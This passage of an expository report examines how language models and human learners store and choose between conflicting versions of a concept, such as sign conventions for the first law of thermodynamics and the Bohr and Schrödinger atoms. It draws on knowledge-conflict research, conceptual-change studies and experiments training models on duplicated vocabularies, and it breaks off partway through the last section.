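# How Language Models Represent and Reconcile Conflicting Conventions for the Same Concept

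## What is a conflicting convention, and where does a language model keep what it knows?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages, whose writers disagree about many concepts. Some writers are mistaken, but often they disagree without anyone being wrong. For example, chemists and physicists give the same quantity opposite signs, school teachers describe the atom more simply than university lecturers do, and doctors in two countries follow different guidelines. The model learns from all these accounts but has to produce a single answer when someone asks a question. How it stores the competing accounts and what determines which one it gives are open research questions that affect whether anyone can say what a model believes.

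The first law of thermodynamics is a compact example. It applies the conservation of energy to heat and work: the internal energy of a system, written U, changes by exactly as much energy as enters or leaves. Suppose that a gas takes in 100 joules (J) of heat and, as it expands, does 40 J of work on a piston. It has gained 60 J. Many authors of physics textbooks write the law as

ΔU = Q − W

where ΔU is the change in internal energy, Q is the heat that the gas takes in and W is the work that the gas does. Here W = +40 J, and 100 − 40 = 60. Many authors of chemistry textbooks write

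ΔU = Q + W

where W is the work that the surroundings do on the gas. An expanding gas pushes the surroundings back, so now W = −40 J, and 100 + (−40) = 60. Nave, in *First Law of Thermodynamics*, a page of the online reference HyperPhysics, calls the two forms the same law, with a different definition of W.

According to *The First Law of Thermodynamics*, a chapter from an introductory physics textbook, physicists and engineers developed the subject to build better heat engines, which take in heat and put out work, so they naturally counted the work output as positive. Chemists more often deal with work done on a system, so they count that work as positive. The convention also differs by period. According to teaching notes from Kiel University, the nineteenth-century physicist Rudolf Clausius introduced the minus sign, while modern science teaching tends to follow the International Union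 of Pure and Applied Chemistry and use the plus sign.

Combining the formula from one book with the sign from the other gives a wrong answer. The chemist's formula with the physicist's sign gives 100 + 40 = 140 J, and the physicist's formula with the chemist's sign gives 100 − (−40) = 140 J. This is wrong under any choice of definitions, because a gas that received 100 J and gave some of it away cannot have gained 140 J. Either book used alone would have led to the right answer. A hybrid is an answer like this one, which combines incompatible parts of two accounts.

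### Four kinds of disagreement

In this report, a "version" is any one of several competing accounts of a concept. Versions can compete in different ways, and what counts as a right answer depends on how they compete.

A convention is a choice of definition, sign, unit or notation that a community could have made differently without being wrong. Statements in one convention can be translated exactly into another. For example, replacing W with −W turns the physicist's form of the first law of thermodynamics, ΔU = Q − W, into the chemist's, ΔU = Q + W. *First Law of Thermodynamics*, a section of OpenStax's free university physics textbook, includes a problem in which a system gains 300 J of internal energy while 400 J of work is done on it. The book uses the physicist's convention, so W is −400 J and Q = 300 − 400 = −100 J, meaning that heat left the system. A chemist would enter the work as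 +400 J and also get −100 J for Q.

When a question does not name the convention, the right answer depends on which quantity it asks for. The change in internal energy is 60 J under either convention. W is +40 J or −40 J, and either is correct if the answer also gives the definition or says that the gas did 40 J of work. People who write tests for language models try to remove this ambiguity. *From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) states units and sign conventions explicitly in its thermodynamics questions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, found unspecified conventions in their draft problems during trial runs and rewrote them. Some models still answered in a standard convention when the problem had specified a different one. Specifying the convention makes marking fair, but the scores then provide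 little evidence about a model's default, which is the convention it uses when the prompt does not specify one.

Simplified and advanced models of the same thing do not translate into each other. Niels Bohr's model of electrons circling a nucleus is easy to teach and useful within limits, but quantum mechanics is more accurate and contains nothing that corresponds to the orbits. If a question names neither model, a correct answer follows the advanced one wherever their results differ. The simplified model is acceptable within its limits, or when the wording makes clear that the person is asking about a school exercise.

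Some rules and facts hold only for a particular time or place. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example that depends on the date, which is that Argentina's men were football's world champions from 2022 until the final of 2026. Statements like these contradict each other only when they leave out the place or date. If a question doesn't specify either, a correct answer gives what holds now where the person asking is. If that location is unknown, the answer names the place along with the rule. Dates are particularly difficult for a language model because the present is always later than the last text in its training data.

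Plain errors also differ from conflicting conventions, because no textbook tradition, date or country makes them true, and they stay wrong however the question is worded. Geißler and colleagues used common misconceptions as wrong options in their test, including the idea that "adiabatic" (without exchange of heat) means the same as "reversible". A gas that rushes into a vacuum inside an insulated box exchanges no heat, but it will not go back by itself.

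The boundaries are not always this clear. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report surveys that asked whether someone who has never skied, but has learned about it from books and videos, knows how to ski. Among Japanese speakers, 68% said yes, compared with 19% of English speakers. The pattern reversed for someone who gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without practice. About four in five English speakers said this person knows how to sing, compared with fewer than one in five Japanese speakers. This reversal makes it hard to explain the gap by one group being more generous. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the English and Japanese expressions carry different concepts, and that the opposing judgments are equally valid. On that reading, the disagreement is about definition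 and belongs with the conventions, although translating between the two expressions takes a sentence of explanation, while the first law needs only a change of sign.

Training text rarely shows which kind of disagreement it contains. Truman State University's *The First Law and the Sign Convention used in Thermodynamics* (2011), a chemistry course page, explains why work is negative when a gas expands but never mentions that physicists use the opposite sign. OpenStax gives only the minus form of the first law, ΔU = Q − W. A reader comparing the two pages can see that they agree, but a model is trained on them as separate stretches of text, perhaps billions of words apart.

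### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one of them, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "the first law is ΔU = Q", a model might give the minus sign a probability of 60% and the plus sign 40% (the figures are invented). These probabilities are in effect an average over the versions of the law that the preceding text leaves open.

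Suppose the model samples the plus sign. That sign is now part of the text the model continues, so the correct value of W is −40 J. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out that because generation runs from left to right, one sampled token can strongly influence everything after it. This influence is useful for conventions, because a model that fits the sign of W to the formula already on the page will reach 60 J whichever formula it wrote. If it instead sampled the sign independently, with the same 60:40 odds, it would produce a hybrid of the two conventions with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, nearly half the time.

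The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the program transforms its input. During training, the developer's software compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. What the model stores this way is its parametric knowledge. The context is the text available to the model when it produces the next token, including the user's question, any document a search tool has fetched, and the model's own answer so far. Each conversation has a new context but ordinarily uses the same weights, so a user who adds "use the chemistry convention" changes only the context. To change the weights, a developer has to train the model again. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind, usually on a smaller and more selective set of texts.

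Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass tokens through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this state and adds something to it. The layer's attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens. For example, a head could use the word "chemistry" in the question to influence which sign comes next. The layer's feed-forward block works on each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into probabilities for the next token.

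Where the model stores the first law is less clear than the diagram suggests. Many researchers have assumed that factual knowledge sits mainly in the feed-forward blocks. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes an experiment that counts against this. Augenstein's group removed most of the neurons, the individual units of those blocks, and the model's predictions hardly changed. Augenstein suspects that the weights of the attention heads hold much of the knowledge. However, the result would be the same if the model stored duplicate copies of each fact, since removing one copy does no harm while another remains. We can safely say that parametric knowledge is in the weights, but not that each fact is stored in a single place.

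Researchers can also examine the internal state directly by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the state's list of numbers. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which a probe's accuracy differed by 40% from the accuracy of the same model's written answers. Information can evidently be present in the state without reaching the answer. However, a successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the state, not that the model uses it.

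### Knowledge conflicts

Researchers call clashes between these sources knowledge conflicts, and most papers use the classification from Xu and colleagues' survey, which has three types. A context-memory conflict is a disagreement between the context and the model's parametric knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues create one by telling a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asking it for the capital of Poland. An intra-memory conflict is a disagreement within the parametric knowledge itself. An inter-context conflict is a disagreement between two pieces of the context, as when a search returns an old document and a new one that contradicts it.

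Intra-memory conflict is the category closest to the sign of W, but its definition is the least settled. Xu and colleagues identify it by behaviour: the model gives different answers to questions that mean the same but are worded differently. They attribute it fundamentally to inconsistencies in the training text, and also to random sampling and later edits to the weights. Augenstein defines it by its cause, contradictory representations of a fact in the training data. A model can meet one definition without meeting the other. Random sampling may produce two answers where the model has stored only one version with little confidence. A model may also have learned both forms of the first law without its answers showing the conflict, if it always writes a minus for physicists and a plus for chemists. The stored knowledge is what matters for conventions, and varied answers are one of several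 signs of it.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that set a true fact against a false one, so its relevance to conflicting conventions has to be argued. Of the eleven datasets that Xu and colleagues list, five test context-memory conflict, five test inter-context conflict and one tests intra-memory conflict. They also observe that researchers mostly create the conflicts artificially, by generating false or misleading information. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) similarly reports, a year later, that most datasets are made by swapping one name for another or by having a model write contradictions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict.

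Experiments with false facts are arguably relevant to conflicting conventions. Training adjusts the weights toward the next token whether sources differ over a fact or a sign, so the same machinery has to handle both. But a false capital usually stands alone in the prompt, whereas ΔU = Q + W appears in chemistry texts alongside reactions and flasks, and the physics version appears alongside engines and pistons. A model can use that context to distinguish the versions, so conventions may be easier to handle than the experiments with false facts would suggest. They are also scored differently, because a one-word answer is enough to show whether a model chose London or Warsaw, but detecting a mix of two conventions requires checking the formula and the sign of W together.

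There is also direct evidence that the kind of disagreement matters. Augenstein reports tests on static facts, facts that change over time and facts that depend on one's viewpoint. A contradicting context changed models' answers more readily on facts that never change than on changeable ones, the opposite of what one might expect. If behaviour differs that much between kinds of fact, a result about false capitals can at best suggest a hypothesis about how models handle the sign of W.

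## What happens to a student's simplified model when an advanced one is learned?

People also learn several versions of the same concept, usually one after another. For example, many learn Bohr's model of the atom at school and the quantum model years later at university. Psychologists and education researchers have asked for decades whether the new model replaces the old one in the student's mind or coexists with it. They can't observe this directly in a person's memory, so they infer it from errors, delays and brain activity.

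### Replacement or coexistence

For a long time, most researchers assumed that the advanced model replaces the simplified one. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) lays out the reasoning. Some learning only adds facts to concepts a person already has, as when someone reads the history of an unfamiliar country. Other learning revises the concepts themselves, as when a child who thinks the Earth is flat comes to think of it as a ball. Researchers call this revision conceptual change and usually describe it as converting one system of concepts into another. On this description, the earlier way of thinking should no longer be accessible, because its concepts no longer exist.

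Some observations suggest that a simplified model survives after a student learns an advanced one. Young children deny that plants are alive, and they typically drop the idea by age eight or nine. Yet in an experiment that Goldberg and Thompson-Schill published in 2009, biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. People with Alzheimer's disease accept explanations such as "rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink", as young children do, while healthy adults of the patients' age reject them. The childhood idea would be unlikely to return with illness if learning had erased it.

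Several educators had already argued for coexistence on other grounds. In 1993 Cedric Linder proposed that teachers spend less effort on changing students' conceptions and more on helping them recognize which conception suits which context. Two years later Eduardo Mortimer introduced the "conceptual profile", a person's set of ways of understanding one concept, each useful in its own setting. For example, a chemist can treat water as a continuous liquid when pouring it and as a collection of molecules when explaining why it evaporates. Keith Taber wrote of "manifold conceptions" after following a chemistry student who explained chemical bonds sometimes by the atoms' supposed need for full electron shells, sometimes by electrical attraction and sometimes by a fall in energy. Patrice Potvin places more emphasis on competition in his account of "conceptual prevalence", in which several conceptions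 remain available and learning changes which one usually prevails.

These proposals imply different goals for teaching. For Linder and Mortimer, a student succeeds by matching the conception to the situation, whereas for Potvin the scientific conception has to prevail lastingly over the others. Which goal makes sense depends on the models involved. A student loses nothing by never using the flat Earth model again, but one who could no longer use the orbiting electron model would lose something physicists still use for simple problems.

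### Slow answers to easy questions

To test whether old ideas survive, Shtulman and Valcarcel measured how quickly people judge short statements. Asking directly would not settle the question, because an adult who once thought that the Sun circles the Earth will now deny it. "Rocks are composed of matter" is true and seems true even to a child, while "numbers are composed of matter" is false and seems false. Intuition misleads people about "air is composed of matter," which is true although air seems like empty space, and "fire is composed of matter," which is false although people can see and feel fire. Later papers call statements intuitive when science and intuition agree and counterintuitive when they disagree. Since the wording is otherwise the same, a person who has fully replaced the childhood idea should have no more trouble with air than with rocks.

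In the 2011 experiment, 65 undergraduates judged 200 such statements, twenty in each of ten fields from fractions to evolution. They took an average of 3.77 seconds to judge counterintuitive statements and 3.32 seconds to judge intuitive ones. The delay appeared in all ten fields and was statistically significant in eight. Students were also less accurate on counterintuitive statements. On statements about matter, they were right 90% of the time when science and intuition agreed and 61% when they did not.

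Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger version in 2012, with 150 college students and 200 statements. The delay was again almost half a second, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. The conflict appeared in 86% of the fifty concepts the statements covered, so it was not limited to a few stubborn misconceptions.

Old ideas that survive a few years of university show no sign of fading from disuse over a lifetime. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the test to 104 younger adults, about 20 years old on average, and 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The two groups were equally accurate overall, but counterintuitive statements delayed the younger group by an average of 0.36 seconds and the older group by 0.69 seconds. Part of this difference arises because older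 people respond more slowly in general. As a share of the time spent on intuitive statements, the delay was about 10% for the younger adults and 16% for the older. Fractions also contributed heavily to the difference, with a delay of 2.11 seconds in the older group.

Ten of the older adults were science professors. Their accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones, compared with 13 points for humanities professors and 20 for older adults who were not professors. Their delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 and 0.72 seconds in the other two groups. The difference in delay was not statistically significant, and Shtulman and Harrington treat the delays as comparable. But with only ten science professors, the study could easily have missed a real reduction. The statements also covered ten fields, so each professor was an expert in only some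 of them.

Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried to reduce the conflict directly. They reasoned that a helpful context might steer people to the scientific interpretation before the intuitive one came to mind, so that they would answer faster and more accurately. Or both interpretations might still come to mind and the context would only help people choose between them, so that accuracy would rise but the delay would remain.

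In Shtulman and Young's first experiment, 100 undergraduates judged 480 statements about life and matter, with an image shown for two seconds between statements. One group saw textbook-style science pictures, such as force diagrams between statements about weight. Another saw everyday photographs, such as dumbbells and scales, and a third saw only a cross. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high with the textbook pictures as in either of the other groups, but responses were no faster overall. Shtulman and Young think the pictures helped by bringing to mind the scientific meaning of words like "weight". However, the improvement was not reliably larger for counterintuitive statements than for intuitive ones, so the pictures may have helped partly by making students more careful.

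The second experiment is more convincing because it has a better control. Shtulman and Young gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter, and tested them on both topics before and after it. The lesson stated the scientific principles and explicitly refuted the common misconception, for example by pointing out that vapours are material although people cannot see or feel them. In the topic of the lesson, accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The gap did not shrink in the other topic. Students also became faster, but by about the same amount in both topics, which suggests that the speedup came from practice with the task. After the lesson, students answered more counterintuitive statements correctly but still took longer on them than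 on intuitive ones.

Shtulman and Young conclude that learning science is "a process of accretion rather than refinement", in which people acquire additional representations and must learn to prioritize them. Their result supports this for short lessons. It is less certain whether years of practice could remove the delay in judging counterintuitive statements. Professional scientists still show the delay, but they judge these statements faster than other people do.

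### Other explanations for the delay

The word "suppresses" in the title of Shtulman and Valcarcel's 2012 paper, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, implies that the intuitive answer comes to mind and the person has to hold it back. A half-second delay is compatible with this mechanism, but also with several other explanations.

Students may be slower on counterintuitive statements partly because they learned those facts less well, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Scientific American raises the possibility, and the error rates provide some evidence for it. In the 2011 experiment, students were right on only 47% of the counterintuitive statements about evolution, slightly worse than guessing. A student who never learned natural selection has no scientific theory to coexist with the intuition. Bonar reports in *science fact or fiction* that overall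 accuracy in the 2012 study ranged from 59% to 89%. The most accurate students in that study were especially slow on counterintuitive statements, but if poor learning fully explained the delay, they should have been faster. The delay also persisted in the 2011 data after Shtulman and Valcarcel removed the wrong answers.

The delay may instead come from language. The words "tiger" and "alive" occur together more often than "mushroom" and "alive", and a reader may process familiar pairings faster. Association can mislead people, since most accept that cows drink milk although nobody has a theory of cows that implies it. *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations* (Shtulman and Legare, 2020) compared this explanation with the one based on intuitive theories. The researchers had 134 undergraduates judge statements about life and matter, then tried to predict accuracy and speed on each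 statement from two measures. The first was the share of documents about a thing, in a database of millions, that also contained the relevant scientific word. The second came from students' ratings of whether the thing moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings, or, for matter, whether people can see, feel and lift it.

The ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy and 26% of the variation in speed, while word co-occurrence explained 10% and 5%. Both mattered, but the students' picture of what living or material things are like explained three to five times as much of the variation. The comparison probably underestimates the effect of language, because counting shared documents is a crude measure of association that gives the same score to "the Sun revolves around the Earth" and "the Earth revolves around the Sun". Shtulman and Legare note that a subtler statistical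 measure of word meaning might predict more, but this might be because it captures part of the intuitive theory itself.

The delay might also come from ambiguity, a possibility especially relevant to conflicting versions of a concept. "Air has weight" is true if weight means the pull of gravity on a mass, and arguably false if it means heaviness in the hand. A student who knows both senses may be slow only because the question does not specify one. Shtulman and Legare reject this interpretation, partly because scientists show the same delay after a career of using the scientific sense. But scientists also know the everyday sense, so this is weak evidence. The lesson experiment is stronger evidence, because students who have just learned that all matter has weight, and who answer accordingly, have little reason to wonder which sense the experimenter means, yet the delay remained. Ambiguity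 is also an implausible explanation for statements such as "the Earth revolves around the Sun".

Researchers also disagree about what the surviving ideas are. Some regard them as theories with connected parts, others as loose fragments that come to mind in particular situations. Shtulman and Harrington favour the first view because the delay appeared in at least four of the five concepts they tested in each field. But the same pattern would be expected if people held many separate fragments, so it does not settle the question.

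The timing evidence therefore supports coexistence more strongly than it supports suppression. Competition between two similarly strong answers could delay a response even if the student suppresses neither. To establish suppression, researchers need direct evidence that students inhibit one of the answers.

### Looking for suppression in the brain

Some researchers have looked for it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. In an influential 2014 study, Steve Masson and colleagues showed simple electric circuits to physics undergraduates, who had taken at least five college physics courses, and to arts and humanities undergraduates, who had taken none. The circuits were meant to evoke a common misconception, that a single wire from a battery is enough to light a bulb. The physics students had more activity than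 the others in parts of the frontal lobes that researchers associate with inhibiting a ready response, and in the anterior cingulate cortex, which they associate with detecting errors and conflict. Masson's group took this as a sign that the physics students still had the misconception and were inhibiting it.

The physics students also differed from the others in their overall knowledge of circuits, so their greater frontal activity might reflect the work of applying that knowledge. The literature often calls these participants experts, but they had not yet finished a first degree.

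In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) improved on both points. They scanned 25 physicists and compared each physicist's responses to different statements, so knowledge of physics did not differ between the conditions. The physicists judged 64 statements about physics and 64 about biology. For half the statements in each field, a naive idea leads to the wrong answer, and the rest were matched statements for which the same idea leads to the right one.

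In physics, the physicists' accuracy was 96% when the naive idea gave the right answer and 81% when it gave the wrong one. Their response times were 3.54 and 4.18 seconds, a delay of 0.64 seconds. In biology the delay was 0.27 seconds. The longer delay in physics is surprising if expertise weakens naive ideas, since physicists have far more practice at overcoming them in physics. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that the physicists reasoned more about statements in their own field, but caution that the comparison is speculative because they had not matched the statements between fields for length.

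The scans showed more activity in several frontal regions when the naive idea was misleading. With physics and biology combined, this result passed a correction for testing many brain locations at once. The physics-only comparisons used a looser threshold without that correction. The group had expected misleading statements to increase activity in the anterior cingulate in both fields, but found the increase only in biology. They propose that physicists inhibit naive ideas in both fields but feel less certain of their answers in biology. That is possible, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data.

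The inference itself is also uncertain, because the same frontal regions are active in many kinds of mental work, including holding information in memory and switching between tasks. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for concluding from activity in a region that a particular mental process took place. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation depends on reverse inference and recommend considerable caution. There is little other evidence. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found 25 studies in education journals between 2000 and 2019, only one of which concerned learning physics.

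Negative priming, a behavioural method, tests suppression more directly. People who have just inhibited an idea should be briefly slower to use it on the next problem, even when it gives the right answer there. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues cite an experiment by Lanoë and colleagues that found this after-effect with arithmetic word problems. Mathematics experts showed it too, though less strongly than other people. This is better evidence of inhibition than a delay or a scan, and it suggests that expertise reduces the need for inhibition without eliminating it.

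### Two models of the atom in one exam

Nobody teaches children that plants are not alive, but teachers introduce the orbiting electron deliberately, as a step towards a better model. In Bohr's model of hydrogen, the electron is a point particle that circles the nucleus at a fixed radius. In Schrödinger's, it is described by a probability cloud spread over a range of distances. The two models agree on hydrogen's energy levels, the lowest of which is −13.6 electronvolts. But in that lowest state, Bohr's model puts the electron exactly 0.053 nanometres from the nucleus, while in Schrödinger's this is only the most probable distance. A student who gives the right energy could therefore be using either model, and an examiner has to ask about distance to find out which.

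Educators have argued over whether to teach Bohr's model at all. Fischler and Lichtfeldt advised against it in a widely cited 1992 study. They compared about 100 secondary-school students whose course avoided the Bohr model with about 100 who took a more standard course. When asked why atoms are stable, 68% of the first group and 7% of the second gave an explanation based on the quantum uncertainty principle. In *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it*, McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2008) find this unconvincing because Fischler and Lichtfeldt did not describe the standard course, so the difference could have come from anything else that the new course did better.

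McKagan and colleagues collected their own evidence over four semesters of a modern physics course for engineering students at the University of Colorado. On the final exam, students had to describe a hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state, including how to think about the electron's distance from the nucleus. The researchers didn't name a model in the question because they wanted to see which models students would use unprompted. They recorded every model in each answer.

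In the first semester, students also answered a follow-up question about what would happen if one of the atom's quantum numbers increased, which can be answered only with the Schrödinger model. McKagan and colleagues suspected that this question was influencing students' answers to the main question, so they removed it. After the second semester, they also changed the course. It had covered the early models, then about five weeks of wave physics, and then Schrödinger's atom, with little reference back to the early models. In the revised course, lecturers explicitly related Schrödinger's atom to the earlier models and explained why it was an improvement.

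| Semester | Follow-up question | Course connected the models | Used Schrödinger's model | Used only Bohr's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2005 | Yes | Little | 72% | 23% |
| Spring 2006 | No | Little | 60% | 29% |
| Autumn 2006 and spring 2007 | No | Yes | 76–80% | 13–16% |

Without the follow-up, use of the Schrödinger model fell by 12 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant and the courses were otherwise similar, so the follow-up is the most likely cause. It included no information about electron clouds and no instruction to change models. Some students evidently had the Schrödinger model available but used it only when a neighbouring question called for it. This fits well with the two models coexisting, although the comparison was between different students in different semesters, who were not randomly assigned.

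The change to the course had a larger effect, and it did not depend on a hint in the exam. A new lecturer took over at the same time, which could have contributed, but McKagan and colleagues found no significant differences between the four semesters on 23 multiple-choice questions common to all the exams. Results were similar in two courses in Germany and Greece that also contrasted the models, where 77% and 99% of students drew a quantum atom at the end.

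McKagan and colleagues conclude that teaching Bohr's model is not an obstacle to learning Schrödinger's. They showed only that most students can learn Schrödinger's model after being taught Bohr's. They could not test whether students would do better without Bohr's model, because no lecturer on the course was willing to leave it out. Their more useful finding for this report is that students were more likely to use Schrödinger's model when the course had taught them how it related to Bohr's.

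### How hybrids arise

McKagan and colleagues had planned to assign each student one model, but could not because many answers contained more than one. Some students kept the models separate, describing what Bohr, de Broglie and Schrödinger each proposed and labelling each description. Others blended the models without noticing. One drew a cloud of probability and, in the same answer, described an "orbiting electron". These descriptions conflict because an orbit is a definite path, and electrons have no definite path in the cloud model. In this report, only the blended answers count as hybrids.

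*Insights into teaching quantum mechanics in secondary and lower undergraduate education* (Krijtenburg-Lewerissa, Pol and colleagues, 2017), a review of 74 studies, describes a similar mixture in students who are between classical and quantum thinking. These students accept that electrons have both wave and particle behaviour but still picture a single electron in classical terms, typically as travelling along a wavy path. They combine the wave from quantum mechanics with the path from classical mechanics. The resulting electron fits neither theory, just as 140 J fits neither textbook convention for the first law.

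Some hybrids come from the teaching. Taber argued in 2003 that the atom in school chemistry is an incoherent hybrid of historical models. A curriculum may present atoms as the basic, indivisible units of matter and soon afterwards divide them into protons, neutrons and electrons. According to Taber, such leftovers from older models encourage students to explain reactions by saying that atoms want full electron shells. A student who gives this explanation may be faithfully repeating what was taught.

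Researchers do not always agree on what counts as a hybrid. In de Broglie's 1924 model, the electron is a standing wave on a ring with the same radius as Bohr's orbit. McKagan and colleagues teach it as a useful bridge between Bohr and Schrödinger, while other researchers regard it as an inappropriate blend of the two. The model borrows from an older one, but its parts fit together, since the ring must hold a whole number of wavelengths and this explains why only certain orbits occur. Researchers also disagree about the electron cloud. Some accept a description of it as electrons moving very fast around the nucleus, which others would mark as a mixture. Anyone scoring answers for hybrids has to decide beforehand which combinations are inconsistent, and experts may not agree on which ones are.

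### From students to language models

This research found that learners keep both the old and new versions of a concept, that cues determine which one they use, and that they sometimes combine the two into a hybrid. Each finding suggests a particular kind of test for a language model.

A student's old idea interferes even when nobody has mentioned it, which is stronger evidence of coexistence than an ability to describe the idea when asked. A historian can describe an abandoned theory of combustion without any risk of using it, so a language model's ability to describe Bohr's atom on request is not enough to show coexistence. The equivalent of the student evidence would be lower accuracy, or less probability on the right answer, for "air is composed of matter" than for "rocks are composed of matter".

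McKagan's follow-up question is a good template for testing selection by cue. It didn't mention a model or include an instruction, but it made sense only in one version. A researcher could add a similar question to a prompt and see whether the answer to the main question changes. A test for hybrids has to cover at least two points on which the versions differ, such as the formula and the sign of W in the first law.

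The most serious limit of the analogy is that none of the studies above tested a convention. The timing and imaging studies dealt mainly with naive intuitions, which children form from experience without being taught. Everyday life keeps reinforcing these intuitions, since the Sun does appear to move across the sky. Taught simplifications often come with a name and a warning about where they fail. The studies of the atom dealt with one of these and did not time anyone. The best evidence for lasting interference therefore concerns intuitions, which are the least like the two sign conventions in the first law, where both choices are correct and a learner has nothing to overcome.

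A language model trained only on text has no perceptual experience, so anything in it that works like an intuition has to come from patterns in what people wrote. Shtulman and Legare found that word associations explained much less of students' behaviour than intuitive theories did, but this may not hold for a system trained to predict words. Students also spend years with the simplified model before they meet the advanced one, whereas a language model's initial training usually mixes school worksheets with university textbooks. Fine-tuning on new material is closer to the student's experience.

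Studying language models also requires different measurements. A standard transformer performs about the same amount of computation for every token in a given context, so an internal conflict does not slow it down as it would a person. Instead of response times, researchers would have to use the probabilities of competing answers or the length of any written reasoning. Frontal brain activity has no known counterpart in these models, and the common use of "suppression" to describe students is not enough reason to apply the term to models.

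Models are easier to study than students in one respect, because a researcher can ask the same model a question thousands of times, with and without the cue, starting from identical weights each time. The Colorado percentages describe classes, so a fall from 72% to 60% cannot show whether any particular student would have answered both ways. Repeating the exam with the same student would not settle this either, because the student would remember the first attempt.

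## Can a model use in one form what it learned in another?

A model trained on physics and chemistry textbooks sees the first law of thermodynamics written as both ΔU = Q − W and ΔU = Q + W. Apart from the sign of W, the books teach nearly the same content. For example, both say that heating a gas raises its internal energy and that letting it push a piston lowers it. The model could store this shared content once and use it with either formula, or it could store the whole subject twice. If it stores it twice, it may be unable to use a result learned from physics books when answering a chemist's question. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) call this separate storage compartmentalization and measure the harm it does.

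### The same text in eight ciphers

Howe and Wingate constructed an extreme case in which two presentations of the same content share no surface features. A language model receives each token as an ID number. They made c copies of a vocabulary of V = 16,384 tokens, numbered the copies from 0 to c − 1, and gave token t the ID jV + t in copy j. If "gas" is number 500 in copy 0, it is 16,884 in copy 1 and 33,268 in copy 2. They then divided the training text equally among the copies, so with c = 8, each copy encodes an eighth of the text. The grammar, facts and style are the same throughout, but nothing in the model's starting weights indicates that 500 and 16,884 are the same word.

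They trained models with between 1.1 million and about 1 billion parameters (individual weights) on 131 billion tokens of web text, and tested how well each model predicted unseen text. They measured this with the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 4.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.1%.

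The model with 41.9 million parameters needed 5.0 times as many training steps to reach a loss of 4.5 with eight vocabularies as with one. If it had learned each cipher separately, from an eighth of the text, it might have needed up to eight times as many. But the lower figure does not prove that the model shared what it learned across ciphers, because learning is not strictly proportional to the amount of text in each step.

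Models with more vocabularies still performed worse after longer training. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, the final loss was 3.93 with one vocabulary, 4.09 with two and 4.24 with four, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 2.0%, 1.7% and 1.4% for the correct token. Howe and Wingate attribute the difference to limited capacity, since a fixed number of weights has to hold the same patterns several times over. To check this, they gave English one vocabulary and filled the other with more English, with Russian or with random tokens. Compared with training on English alone, adding random tokens did not slow the learning of English, but adding Russian or more English did. Each additional body of structured text evidently takes up capacity, even when the model has already learned the same structure.

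### Translating without merging

A model with several vocabularies can, in principle, learn as well as a model with one. In one experiment, Howe and Wingate gave every copy of a word the same starting values, then let training change each copy independently. This model learned as fast as one with a single vocabulary. In another, they took a fully trained model with one vocabulary, duplicated its input and output weights for each word, and continued training for 2% of the original number of steps. The model returned to its original loss with up to eight vocabularies. Weights that share everything across vocabularies therefore exist, and training preserves them, but training from an ordinary random start does not reach them.

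An obvious remedy is to show the model how the ciphers correspond. Howe and Wingate replaced part of the training data with pairs, each giving a passage in one vocabulary and then in another. The models quickly learned to translate. Given the first half of a pair, a 14.7-million-parameter model predicted the second half almost perfectly, whatever the number of vocabularies. But for most values of c, its loss on ordinary text did not improve. The model could translate between ciphers but still kept separate knowledge of how text continues in each.

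Merging did occur, mainly when there were many vocabularies. At about 1 billion parameters and c = 8, the excess loss stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 until pairs made up half of the data, then fell to between 0.19 and 0.24. With two vocabularies, adding pairs made the loss worse. Without weight decay, a standard technique that continually shrinks the weights during training, the smaller model merged vocabularies only when there were eight. With it, the model could merge six, but only when pairs made up three quarters of the data.

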